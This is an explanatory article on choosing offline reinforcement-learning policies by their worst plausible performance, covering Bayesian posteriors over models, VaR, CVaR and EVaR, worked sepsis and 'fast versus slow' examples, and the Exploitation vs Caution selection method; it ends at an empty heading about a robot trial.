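# Choosing and evaluating policies by their worst plausible performance in offline reinforcement learning

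## What is decided from logged data, and what remains unknown?

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a rule for acting from a fixed set of logged interactions, with no new trials. It suits problems where a computer could learn by trial and error but no one is willing to let it. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, say that most real applications are like this, because experiments on the live system are often unsafe, illegal or costly. A finite log is rarely enough to identify the system that produced it. Many different environments could have generated the same records, and a rule that does well in one of them may do badly in another. One response is to judge each rule by its performance in the worse of the plausible environments, and to prefer a rule that does acceptably in nearly all of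 them.

### The environment, the policy and the log

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state from a given state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

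A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Running a policy for one episode produces rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return in a given environment model, so the same policy can have different values in different models.

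Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care is a common example. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) defines each action as a combination of two doses, one of intravenous fluids and one of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 actions. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) uses a version with 752 states, most of them clusters of similar patient conditions. The reward is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and γ is 0.999, so the value of a treatment policy is close to the probability that the patient survives.

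The log is a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the log, which in the sepsis case is how the doctors acted. The target policy is the one being evaluated, and it usually differs from the behaviour policy.

### One decision and no trial

Somebody eventually has to deploy one policy. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the strict form of the problem, in which the learner has no contact with the real environment before deployment and the policy has to be good from the outset. They also point out that leading methods do not meet this condition in practice, because their developers train a policy, try it in the real environment, adjust the settings and train again.

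*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, describes a 2025 study by Kalitmouttou and colleagues on when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. The study included more than 14,000 patients and projected that mortality would have been lower if the learned rule had guided treatment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that a randomised trial has since found no reduction in mortality from starting vasopressin earlier rather than later. The trial compared start times, so it leaves open whether following the learned rule would reduce mortality.

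How well a log can support the decision depends on its coverage, meaning which states and actions it contains and how often. Yin and colleagues rank the assumptions theorists make about coverage. The strongest is that the behaviour policy tries every action in every reachable state with positive probability. The weakest is that it covers the states and actions one optimal policy would visit. Real logs seldom satisfy the strongest assumption. Doctors, for example, avoid treatments they think are wrong, so a medical log holds few examples of them, perhaps only three or four of the rarest. Valdettaro and Faisal follow earlier sepsis work in excluding any action with fewer than five visits in a given state, a crude precaution that shows practitioners do not trust such small counts.

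### Ignorance and chance

Two kinds of uncertainty surround the outcome of a deployed policy. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which environment is the true one, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance within a known environment: two patients in the same state on the same treatment may fare differently, however well anyone knows the odds. For a random return G and an uncertain model M, the law of total variance separates the two:

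$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big(\mathrm{Var}[G \mid M]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic term measures how much the policy's value varies across plausible models. The aleatoric term measures the spread of returns within each model, averaged over those models.

Valdettaro and Faisal tested the split on a small grid where a random push sometimes moves the agent downwards, whatever action it takes. As expected, the epistemic part shrank towards zero as the log grew, and the aleatoric part rose with the probability of a push. They ran the same test on an older ensemble method, which trains several models separately on the same data and uses their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. By the end of training, its estimate was low however little data it had received, so the method would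 understate epistemic uncertainty most when data is scarce.

The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of uncertainty accumulate differently. If a hospital treats thousands of patients under one policy, good and bad luck largely average out, but uncertainty about the true environment does not, because all the patients share it. If the policy performs badly in that environment, average results will be poor however many patients are treated.

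### Why the best-fitting model misleads

The obvious procedure is to set each transition probability to its frequency in the log, treat the resulting model as correct, and compute the policy with the highest value in it. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows how badly this can fail, using an example with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and appears in the log 10,000 times. Each of the other 999 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and appears in the log once.

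The good action will have failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its observed average is a little under 1. About ten of the 999 bad actions will have succeeded on their only try, so their observed average is exactly 1. The chance that none of them did is about 4 in 100,000. The procedure therefore nearly always picks one of these bad actions, worth 0.01, even though the log contains ample evidence about an action worth 0.99.

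Behind the example stands a general inequality. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π and V̂(π) for its value in the fitted model. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the one that looks best in the model. Buckman and colleagues prove that

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \inf_{\pi}\Big\{[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi)] + [V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)]\Big\} + \sup_{\pi}\Big\{\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)\Big\}$$

The left side is the loss from choosing π̂. The infimum is small if the model does not underestimate the value of at least one good policy by much, which is often the case when the log records competent behaviour. The supremum is the model's largest overestimate of any policy's value. A single large overestimate can therefore lead to choosing a bad policy, while underestimates are mostly harmless.

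Buckman and colleagues defend the example of a thousand actions with such lopsided data by arguing that choosing a policy in a problem with many states resembles choosing among a vast number of actions in one state. The sepsis model, for instance, has 25 actions and some 750 states, so there are up to 25 to the power of about 750 deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state). No hospital log can provide information about more than a tiny fraction of these. Buckman and colleagues also argue, more speculatively, that in most real tasks good policies are rare and bad ones common, so whichever policy the model overrates will probably be bad. How much this matters depends on the data. They cite experiments on Atari games in which learning from the log without allowing for uncertainty worked well when the log was very large and diverse, but failed when it was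 smaller. Valdettaro and Faisal saw the same dependence in random environments with five states and five actions, where each action had between one and ten recorded tries per state. The policy that was optimal in the best-fitting model could be far from good when tries were few, and it improved markedly as they increased.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as a case of regression to the mean, because the highest of many estimates is usually high partly through luck, and a fresh estimate of the same policy tends to be lower. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that the problem can persist even when the policy is chosen with a model from one half of the data and scored with a model from the other half. Flexible models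 pull their estimates towards zero where data are thin. That bias is systematic, so the models from both halves can share it, and the optimiser selects policies that the bias makes look better than they are.

Bastani and colleagues tested model-based evaluation on the assignment of refugees to cities, using synthetic data built so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The standard evaluation still reported employment gains of about 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in the published literature. The simulation shows that a policy's high value in a fitted model is weak evidence that it will perform well in the world. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven policies, 53 relied on this type of evaluation. This does not prove the refugee policies worthless. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the original teams established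 gains with a method that does not depend on a predictive model.

### From counts to a distribution over models

The alternative to a single fitted model is to keep all the models that the log leaves plausible and weight them by how plausible they are. When states and actions are finite in number this takes little more than counting. Suppose that a certain action in a certain state has led n₁ times to state 1, n₂ times to state 2, and so on up to state k. Before looking at the log, the analyst chooses a prior over the unknown transition probabilities. The convenient choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one, with parameters α₁, …, αₖ. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior, the distribution after taking the log into account, by simple addition:

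$$\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha_1 + n_1, \ldots, \alpha_k + n_k)$$

The prior parameters act like counts of imaginary earlier observations. With two possible outcomes, such as failure and success, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to the Beta distribution. If the prior on the failure rate is Beta(a, b), the posterior after x failures in n tries is Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

Getting from there to the quality of a policy takes three steps:

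1. For every state and action, draw one list of transition probabilities from its posterior. Together the lists make up one complete model.
2. Average the transition probabilities over the actions that the policy would take in each state. The result is a table T of the chances of moving from any state to any other under that policy.
3. Solve for the policy's value from each state, v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, where r lists the reward in each state and I is the identity matrix, and average v over the starting states.

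The result is the policy's value in one plausible environment, and so one draw from its posterior value distribution. Repeating the calculation a few thousand times approximates the whole distribution. Its spread is purely epistemic because each value already averages over the chance events within its model. The matrix inversion requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of states, which Valdettaro and Faisal find manageable up to about a thousand states. For larger problems, Fellows and colleagues train an ensemble of neural networks and treat each member as an approximate draw from the posterior.

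The prior can influence the estimates more than its parameter suggests. With 752 possible next states and a prior parameter of 1 for each, the prior counts as much as 752 observations, so five real visits supply less than 1% of the total. Valdettaro and Faisal estimated the parameter from the sepsis data and obtained 0.072, which still adds up to about 54 imaginary observations per action. Under that prior, transitions looked almost random. They then tried a deliberately pessimistic prior that allows only death and the next states seen in the log. This changed both the estimated values and how much the choice of policy mattered. They call this sensitivity to the prior a key limitation.

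The posterior also doesn't account for every kind of uncertainty. Its models all use the same recorded states, so if those states omit something that influenced both treatment and outcome, all the models are biased in the same direction. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists clinicians' judgement and earlier treatment among the things that hospital records may miss. More data from the same source would narrow the posterior without removing that bias.

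### Fast or slow

A case with one state and one step can be worked by hand. An operator must choose between two actions, "fast" and "slow". The log contains 4 tries of fast with 0 failures, and 200 tries of slow with 6 failures. The reward for a success is 1 for fast and 0.7 for slow, and the reward for a failure is 0 for either. The prior on each failure rate is uniform, or Beta(1,1).

| | Fast | Slow |
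|---|---|---|
| Tries, failures | 4, 0 | 200, 6 |
| Value in the best-fitting model | 1.000 | 0.679 |
| Posterior of the failure rate | Beta(1,5) | Beta(7,195) |
| Mean failure rate | 0.167 | 0.035 |
| Mean value | 0.833 | 0.676 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.141 | 0.009 |
| Aleatoric standard deviation | 0.345 | 0.128 |

The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the mean failure rate of fast is 1/6 and its mean value is 5/6, or 0.833. The mean value of slow is 0.7 × 195/202, about 0.676. The prior lowers the value of fast, which was 1 in the best-fitting model, and barely changes the value of slow, but fast still leads by a wide margin.

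But fast's lead over slow rests on four tries. If fast failed one time in three, it would be worth 0.667, slightly less than slow, and four successes in a row would still happen about one time in five. The five-visit rule from the sepsis work would have excluded fast, while an operator who maximises the average would choose it for its mean value of 0.833.

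## What do value at risk and CVaR measure, and of which distribution?

Fast has the higher mean value, 0.833, partly because the models in which it almost never fails raise the mean. An operator who wants acceptable performance in nearly all plausible environments needs a measure that depends on the bad end of the posterior value distribution. The two most common measures are value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), both familiar from finance. Their formulas are short, and mistakes more often come from applying them to the wrong distribution, since a policy's value in an uncertain model and its return in a single episode are different random quantities with different tails.

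### A threshold and a tail average

Let X be an uncertain quantity of which more is better, and let α be a tail level such as 0.05. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define VaR as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\{t : \Pr(X \ge t) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

The value at risk (VaR) of a random variable X at level α is the highest threshold that X reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. If X is a policy's value in a model drawn from the posterior, and its VaR at level 0.05 is 0.6, then the policy's value is at least 0.6 with a posterior probability of at least 95%. The percentile criterion is to choose the policy with the highest such VaR.

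CVaR is the average over the worst α fraction of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, use the name in their title for the same quantity with its sign reversed. They express it through the quantiles q_u(X), where q_u(X) is the point that X falls at or below with probability u. For rewards, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(X)\,du$$

None of the quantiles in this average exceeds the VaR at level α, so CVaR is never higher than VaR. At α = 1 CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

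Another formula makes CVaR easier to work with. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, presented a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the version for rewards:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{z}\Big\{z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-X)_+\big]\Big\}$$

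Here (z − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of z, or zero if X reaches z. The best z is the VaR, so the search over z finds the VaR without needing it in advance. The rest is an ordinary expectation, which can be estimated from a set of sampled models. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, note that linear programming then makes many large problems practical to solve.

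### Fast and slow at the 5% level

The failure rate of fast has a Beta(1,5) posterior, so the probability that fast is worth v or less is v⁵. Setting v⁵ = 0.05 gives a VaR of 0.549. The CVaR is the average of the quantiles below the 0.05 level, which is 5/6 of the VaR, or 0.458. For slow, whose failure rate has a Beta(7,195) posterior, a numerical calculation gives a VaR of about 0.66 and a CVaR of about 0.65.

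Slow is therefore the better choice by both value at risk and CVaR, even though Fast has the higher mean. Slow's CVaR is only about 0.02 below its mean, because its 200 tries make a much worse failure rate unlikely. Fast's is 0.375 below its mean.

The reversal depends on the level α. Slow has the higher VaR when α is below about 0.13 and the higher CVaR when α is below about 0.32. At α = 0.20, an operator would choose fast by VaR and slow by CVaR.

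### Differences in notation

Papers use different sign conventions and different levels for the same tail. Lobo et al. and Hau et al. work with rewards and use a small α for a small tail. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, also work with rewards but use an α near 1 for a small tail. Löhr, Muschalik et al. (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, measure losses, so the bad tail is the upper one, and they use a small level for it. Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures*, also measure losses but use a level near 1. Acerbi and Tasche start from profits and report the result as a loss.

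The table shows how fast's CVaR of 0.458 would appear under each convention, taking a loss to be minus the value.

| Input | Result reported as | Level for the worst 5% | Fast's CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward | 0.05 | 0.458 |
| Reward | Reward | 0.95 | 0.458 |
| Reward | Loss | 0.05 | −0.458 |
| Loss | Loss | 0.05 | −0.458 |
| Loss | Loss | 0.95 | −0.458 |

CVaR equals the mean at level 1 under the definitions above and at level 0 under Wang and Zhou's, so a reader can identify the convention by checking which level gives the mean.

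### What VaR leaves out

Suppose the posterior consists of 20 equally likely models. Policy A is worth 10 in 18 of them and −20 in the other 2. Policy B is worth 6 in all 20.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 |
| VaR at 0.10 | 10 | 6 |
| CVaR at 0.10 | −20 | 6 |
| VaR at 0.09 | −20 | 6 |
| CVaR at 0.09 | −20 | 6 |

At α = 0.10, A has a higher mean and a higher VaR than B, but B has a much higher CVaR. A's VaR is 10 because A is worth at least 10 in exactly 90% of the models. Its value in the other two models has no effect, so its VaR would still be 10 if it were worth −2,000 in both.

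*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) describes VaR as a sort of "best of worst cases". It gives the example of someone who sells insurance against an event with a probability below 5%. The seller earns a little nearly every time and occasionally loses a great deal, but VaR at 5% shows no risk. A treatment policy that is slightly better than current practice in 96% of the plausible models and disastrous in 4% would look equally safe by this measure.

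VaR can also jump when the level barely changes. Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.09 takes the VaR of A from 10 to −20. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR changes continuously with the level. They also explain why VaR is ambiguous at a jump. At exactly 0.10, any threshold between −20 and 10 separates the worst 10% of models from the rest. Lobo and colleagues' definition gives the upper end, 10, while other definitions give the lower end, −20. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, every z in this range gives the same CVaR, −20.

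CVaR also needs care when the distribution has jumps. It is often defined as the mean of X given that X is at or below its VaR, a shortcut that is correct for continuous distributions. At α = 0.15, the VaR of A is 10, and A is worth 10 or less in every model, so the shortcut gives the ordinary mean, 7. The worst 15% of cases consist of the two bad models, with a combined probability of 0.10, and 0.05 of the probability from models where A is worth 10. Their average, the CVaR, is (0.10 × −20 + 0.05 × 10)/0.15 = −10.

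A smooth posterior has no such jumps, but analysts often replace it with a few models. In an ensemble of ten equally weighted models, each has a probability of 10%. With α = 0.05, the tail therefore lies entirely within the worst model, and VaR and CVaR both equal the lowest of the ten values. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises ensemble minima as a coarse approximation that can misrepresent uncertainty where data are limited.

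### Coherence

Financial theorists have set out four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and call a measure that meets them all coherent. Restated for rewards, with ρ as the measure, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as good as Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount c to every outcome raises ρ by c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies ρ by the same constant.
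- Subadditivity of risk: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two risks never makes them worse than the sum of the two taken separately.

CVaR meets all four. Subtracting the variance from the mean, a common alternative, violates monotonicity, as Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. For example, a policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability never does worse than one that always earns 0, but its mean minus its variance is 5 − 25 = −20, which ranks it below the other policy's score of 0.

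VaR fails only subadditivity. Suppose two hospitals each deploy policy A, and failures at the two hospitals are independent. Each hospital's VaR at 0.10 is 10, so the two sum to 20. The combined value is 20 with probability 0.81, −10 with probability 0.18 and −40 with probability 0.01, so the combined VaR is −10. Two policies that each pass a VaR test can therefore fail it when combined. The CVaR is −20 for each hospital and −13 for both together, which is above the sum of −40.

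Acerbi and colleagues give a similar example with two bonds that never default together. With losses measured from the expected payoff, VaR at 5% is 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. Expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. An investor who minimised VaR would put all the money into one bond and lose the benefit of diversification.

This defect does little direct harm when one policy is deployed at one site, because there is nothing to add up. It matters when a regulator approves several policies separately, or when an operator picks one of two policies at random at the start of each episode. In any model, the value of such a mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' values. Its CVaR is therefore at least the weighted average of their CVaRs, but its VaR can be lower than either policy's. For example, an equal mixture of two policies that behave like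 A but fail independently has a VaR of −5 at α = 0.10.

### Entropic risk and EVaR

Some researchers replace the tail with a formula that gives every outcome some weight and bad outcomes far more. The entropic risk measure, with risk aversion θ > 0, is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X)=-\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X}\big]$$

The entropic risk measure approaches the mean as θ goes to 0 and the worst outcome as θ goes to infinity. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) use it in *RASR* because it suits step-by-step optimisation, but they note that it lacks positive homogeneity. Its ranking of policies can therefore depend on the units of reward. With θ = 0.01, policy A scores 6.56 and policy B scores 6, so A ranks higher. If the same rewards are expressed in a unit ten times smaller, the numbers are ten times larger, and B ranks higher, with a score of 60 against about −6.8 for A.

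Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes this dependence by searching over θ:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{\theta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X)+\frac{1}{\theta}\log\alpha\Big\}$$

EVaR is coherent and never higher than CVaR at the same level. For policy A at α = 0.20, VaR is 10, CVaR is −5 and EVaR is about −16.

CVaR and EVaR can both be read as the lowest mean that reweighting the models can produce, under different limits on the reweighting. For CVaR, each model's probability can rise to at most 1/α times its original level. At α = 0.10, the two bad models for policy A can rise from 0.05 each to 0.5 each, which leaves no weight on the others. For EVaR, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reweighted distribution from the original can be at most −log α. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

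### Three distributions for one policy

All these measures accept any random quantity. With an uncertain model M and a return G, there are three main candidates:

- The value across models, E[G | M]. Averaging over chance within each model leaves only epistemic uncertainty.
- The return within one model. The model is fixed, so only aleatoric uncertainty remains.
- The return when both vary. This is the result of one episode in a model drawn from the posterior.

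Lobo and colleagues observe that many reinforcement learning papers apply CVaR and similar measures to aleatoric uncertainty. Two papers that both optimise CVaR may therefore be solving different problems. The figures below for the fast and slow actions, all at α = 0.05, show how much the results depend on which kind of uncertainty the measure is applied to.

| Distribution | Fast: VaR | Fast: CVaR | Slow: VaR | Slow: CVaR |
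|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in the best-fitting model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Values across models | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Returns when both vary | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

In the best-fitting model, fast has a failure rate of zero because the log contains no failures. Its CVaR is therefore 1 however small α is, since an event with probability zero still has probability zero after its weight is multiplied by 20. An operator who optimised CVaR in that model would choose fast and believe the choice was cautious. Löhr and colleagues identify this weakness in existing risk-averse methods: CVaR guards against bad outcomes under one fixed distribution, and may fail where the data are thinnest because that distribution may be wrong.

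When both sources vary, a single try of fast fails with probability 1/6. That is more than 5%, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all failures and both measures are 0. This distribution includes epistemic uncertainty, but the measures can miss large differences between policies when outcomes are all or nothing. In the sepsis problem, where the return is close to 1 for survival and 0 for death, every policy with a death rate above 5% would have a CVaR near 0 for a single patient, so CVaR could not distinguish a policy with 10% mortality from one with 30%. The CVaR of the value across models could, because each value is approximately a survival rate.

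### One episode or a thousand

Suppose one policy's return is 0 or 10, decided by a new toss of a fair coin in each episode. A second policy has the same return in every episode, either 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on the unknown model. The return from a single episode has the same distribution under both policies. It is 0 half the time, so its VaR and CVaR at α = 0.05 are both 0.

Over a thousand episodes, the coin-tossing policy has about a 95% chance of averaging between 4.7 and 5.3, while the other policy will average exactly 0 or exactly 10. The distribution of values across models shows this difference. The coin-tossing policy is worth 5 in every model, so its CVaR is 5, while the other policy's CVaR is 0.

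The example adapts one from *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), which compares a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a version with unequal odds. Two forecasters both put the chance of tails at 1/3, so a test of single predictions cannot distinguish them. One thinks the tosses are independent and gives a run of n tails a probability of 1/3ⁿ. The other thinks the coin always lands the same way and gives the run a probability of 1/3, however long it is.

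Ensembles can have the same problem. Osband and colleagues tested several methods on synthetic classification tasks and scored how far their predictions departed from the true probabilities (lower is better). An ordinary neural network scored 0.129 on single predictions and 1.367 on ten predictions made jointly. A standard ensemble was barely better, at 0.128 and 1.356. Adding random prior functions to the ensemble's members, which keeps their predictions different where data are scarce, lowered the joint score to 1.015. These were small problems with two-dimensional inputs, but the results show that accurate single predictions are weak evidence that an ensemble represents epistemic uncertainty well.

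The appropriate distribution depends partly on who bears the risk. A single patient is exposed to both chance and ignorance about which model is correct, while a hospital with thousands of patients is exposed mainly to the ignorance. Rigter considers expected value in each model a natural criterion for a policy that will run many times. But taking the CVaR of those expected values across models still treats a hospital's patients as interchangeable and does not limit how badly any individual may fare.

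### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance puts numbers on the two sources. Each of the two coin policies has a variance of 25 in one episode. For the policy that tosses a fresh coin, all 25 is aleatoric, and for the one whose payoff depends on the model, all 25 is epistemic. If n episodes run independently in the same unknown model, the variance of their average return is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G_n)=\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)+\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_M\big(\mathrm{Var}[G\mid M]\big)$$

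Only the aleatoric term shrinks as n grows. Epistemic uncertainty accounts for one seventh of the variance in a single try of fast, but more than 99% of the variance in the average of a thousand tries.

Valdettaro and Faisal calculate both terms for problems with many steps without simulating any episodes. After finding the values v in each sampled model, they use the same transition table T and rewards r in a second set of linear equations, which gives the variance of the return from each state:

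$$\mathrm{var}=(I-\gamma^2T)^{-1}c,\qquad c_i=\sum_j T_{ij}(r_i+\gamma v_j)^2-v_i^2$$

Here cᵢ is the variance that a single transition out of state i adds. Across the sampled models, the average of these variances estimates the aleatoric term, and the variance of the values estimates the epistemic term.

In the sepsis model, Valdettaro and Faisal found that the aleatoric part closely tracked the value. The return there is nearly always 0 or 1, so a survival probability of p implies a variance of about p(1 − p). The epistemic part is more informative because it can differ greatly between two states with the same estimated survival probability.

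Variance counts deviations above the mean as heavily as those below it, so it cannot replace a tail measure in general. If the posterior value distribution is close to normal, its mean μ and standard deviation σ determine both tail measures, with VaR at 0.05 equal to about μ − 1.64σ and CVaR to about μ − 2.06σ. These formulas reproduce the figures for slow to within about 0.004. For fast, whose posterior is strongly skewed, they give a CVaR of 0.54 instead of 0.458, which understates the risk where the data are thinnest.

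### Caution at every step

Wang and Zhou prove that the gap between a CVaR-based value and the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, so four times as much data roughly halves it. The result assumes that observations of every action the policy would take accumulate at a steady rate, and more records of other actions would not shrink the gap.

They apply CVaR at each step, however, as though a new model were drawn from the posterior every time, so their value is not the CVaR of the posterior value distribution. Rigter illustrates the effect with a two-step process in which each step goes one of two ways with equal probability, leading to four equally likely final costs. At a level of 0.5, the average cost of the worst half of complete runs is 3. Taking the worse half at each step leaves only the run with the highest cost, 4. A level of 0.05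 applied at every step can therefore be far more cautious than the same level applied once to the whole episode.

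## How is one policy chosen from a list of candidates?

An offline learning project usually produces many policies, because every algorithm has settings, such as the discount factor or the size of a penalty for leaving familiar states, and each combination yields a different policy from the same log. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call the choice among them offline policy selection. They observe that most papers choose by running trials in the real environment, which an operator with only a log cannot do. The operator can instead use the posterior value distribution to score every candidate by the VaR or CVaR of its value across plausible models, taken once over the whole episode, and deploy the candidate with the highest score.

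### Exploitation vs Caution

Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021), in *An Offline Risk-aware Policy Selection Method for Bayesian Markov Decision Processes*, propose this procedure under the name Exploitation vs Caution (EvC). They intend it for cases where robustness is the priority and computing time is no obstacle. The same researchers give the algorithm in full in JFPDA's *Journées Francophones sur la Planification, la Décision et l’Apprentissage* (2022), the proceedings of a French conference on planning and learning. It has five steps:

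1. Collect a list of candidate policies from one or more offline solvers.
2. For one candidate, draw a batch of models from the posterior and compute the candidate's value in each.
3. Sort the values and find two that bracket the chosen quantile with the required confidence. If the gap between them is too wide compared with the range of all the values, draw another batch.
4. When the gap is narrow enough, read off the VaR, or average the values up to that point to get the CVaR.
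5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other candidates and deploy the one with the highest result.

The stopping rule in step 3 limits only the error in the VaR. An operator who selects by CVaR uses the same rule, although the average of the values below the quantile may still be imprecise.

In the 2022 version, the candidates also come from the posterior. The analyst draws a few models, adds the best-fitting one, and solves each with several discount factors. A lower discount factor shortens the planning horizon, which is a crude form of caution because model errors compound over a long plan. The later version accepts candidates from any existing solver, so EvC can be a last step after other offline methods.

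With EvC, the chosen policy's value in the true environment is at least its estimated VaR minus a tolerance, with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). Here α is the tail level and δ is the permitted chance that the quantile estimate is off by more than the tolerance. The tests used α = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, which makes this lower bound about 74%. This is a posterior probability, so it depends on the prior and on the assumption that the recorded states describe the environment adequately.

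The proof also assumes that the chosen policy was fixed beforehand, but the operator picks the policy with the highest estimate, and that estimate may be the highest because it is too high. With 20 candidates and a 1% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong could be as large as 20%. Dividing δ by the number of candidates corrects for this but requires drawing more models.

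The level matters more. At 0.25, the level used in the tests, EvC with VaR would choose fast over slow based on four tries, while EvC with CVaR would choose slow.

### Tests on a ring, a chain and a frozen lake

Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel tested the 2022 version in three small environments: a ring, where the agent has to stay at a goal despite random drift; a chain that contains cycles; and a frozen lake, which is a grid with holes that end the episode.

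| | Ring | Chain | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 5 | 64 |
| Actions | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Deterministic policies | 243 | 32 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Candidates, at most | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| Steps per logged episode | 8 | 8 | 15 |

A policy that acted at random produced the logs. For each log size, the researchers generated 50 logs per environment, with seven different maps for the lake, and measured every chosen policy in the true environment. They compared EvC with the policy that is optimal in the best-fitting model and with four established offline methods:

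- SPIBB stays with the behaviour policy where data are thin, which guarantees with high probability that the result is not much worse than that policy.
- BOPAH limits how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy and tunes that limit on held-out data.
- MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's estimated error.
- MOReL sends the agent to a heavily penalised end state wherever the estimated error exceeds a threshold.

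On the smallest logs, EvC differed significantly from all of these (p < 0.001), and its worst result over the repeated logs was almost always better than theirs. On the lake, it had the highest average with logs of 15 transitions (one episode), and it still handled risk better with logs of up to 150. SPIBB did worse on the 15-transition logs but did not differ significantly from EvC on larger ones. EvC's median result was better than that of the best-fitting model's policy in both the ring and the chain, but significantly so only in the chain.

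The four established methods nearly always did worse than the policy from the best-fitting model. The set-up partly explains this. SPIBB guarantees performance only relative to the behaviour policy, so its guarantee is weak when that policy acts at random. MOPO and MOReL received the true model error, which no real user would have, but the researchers did not tune their penalties to each task as users normally do. Both methods are also better suited to continuous, deterministic environments.

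The researchers ran EvC with VaR at 0.25, CVaR at 0.25 and CVaR at 1, which is the ordinary mean. Surprisingly, they found no significant difference among the three on average, and the mean seemed to do best overall. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore seems to have come from judging candidates in many plausible models instead of one, and little from focusing on the models where a candidate does badly. However, 0.25 is a mild level, and a short list may contain no candidate that does much better in its worst models than the one with the highest mean.

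The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in 2026. The paper's code repository, *Exploitation vs Caution* (EvC), adds comparisons with several variants of NORBU, a robust-optimisation method, and with selection by UnO, which estimates VaR and CVaR from logged returns without a model. According to the abstract, EvC "manages to select robust policies" in simple, discrete environments.

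### A trial with a robot and 26 people

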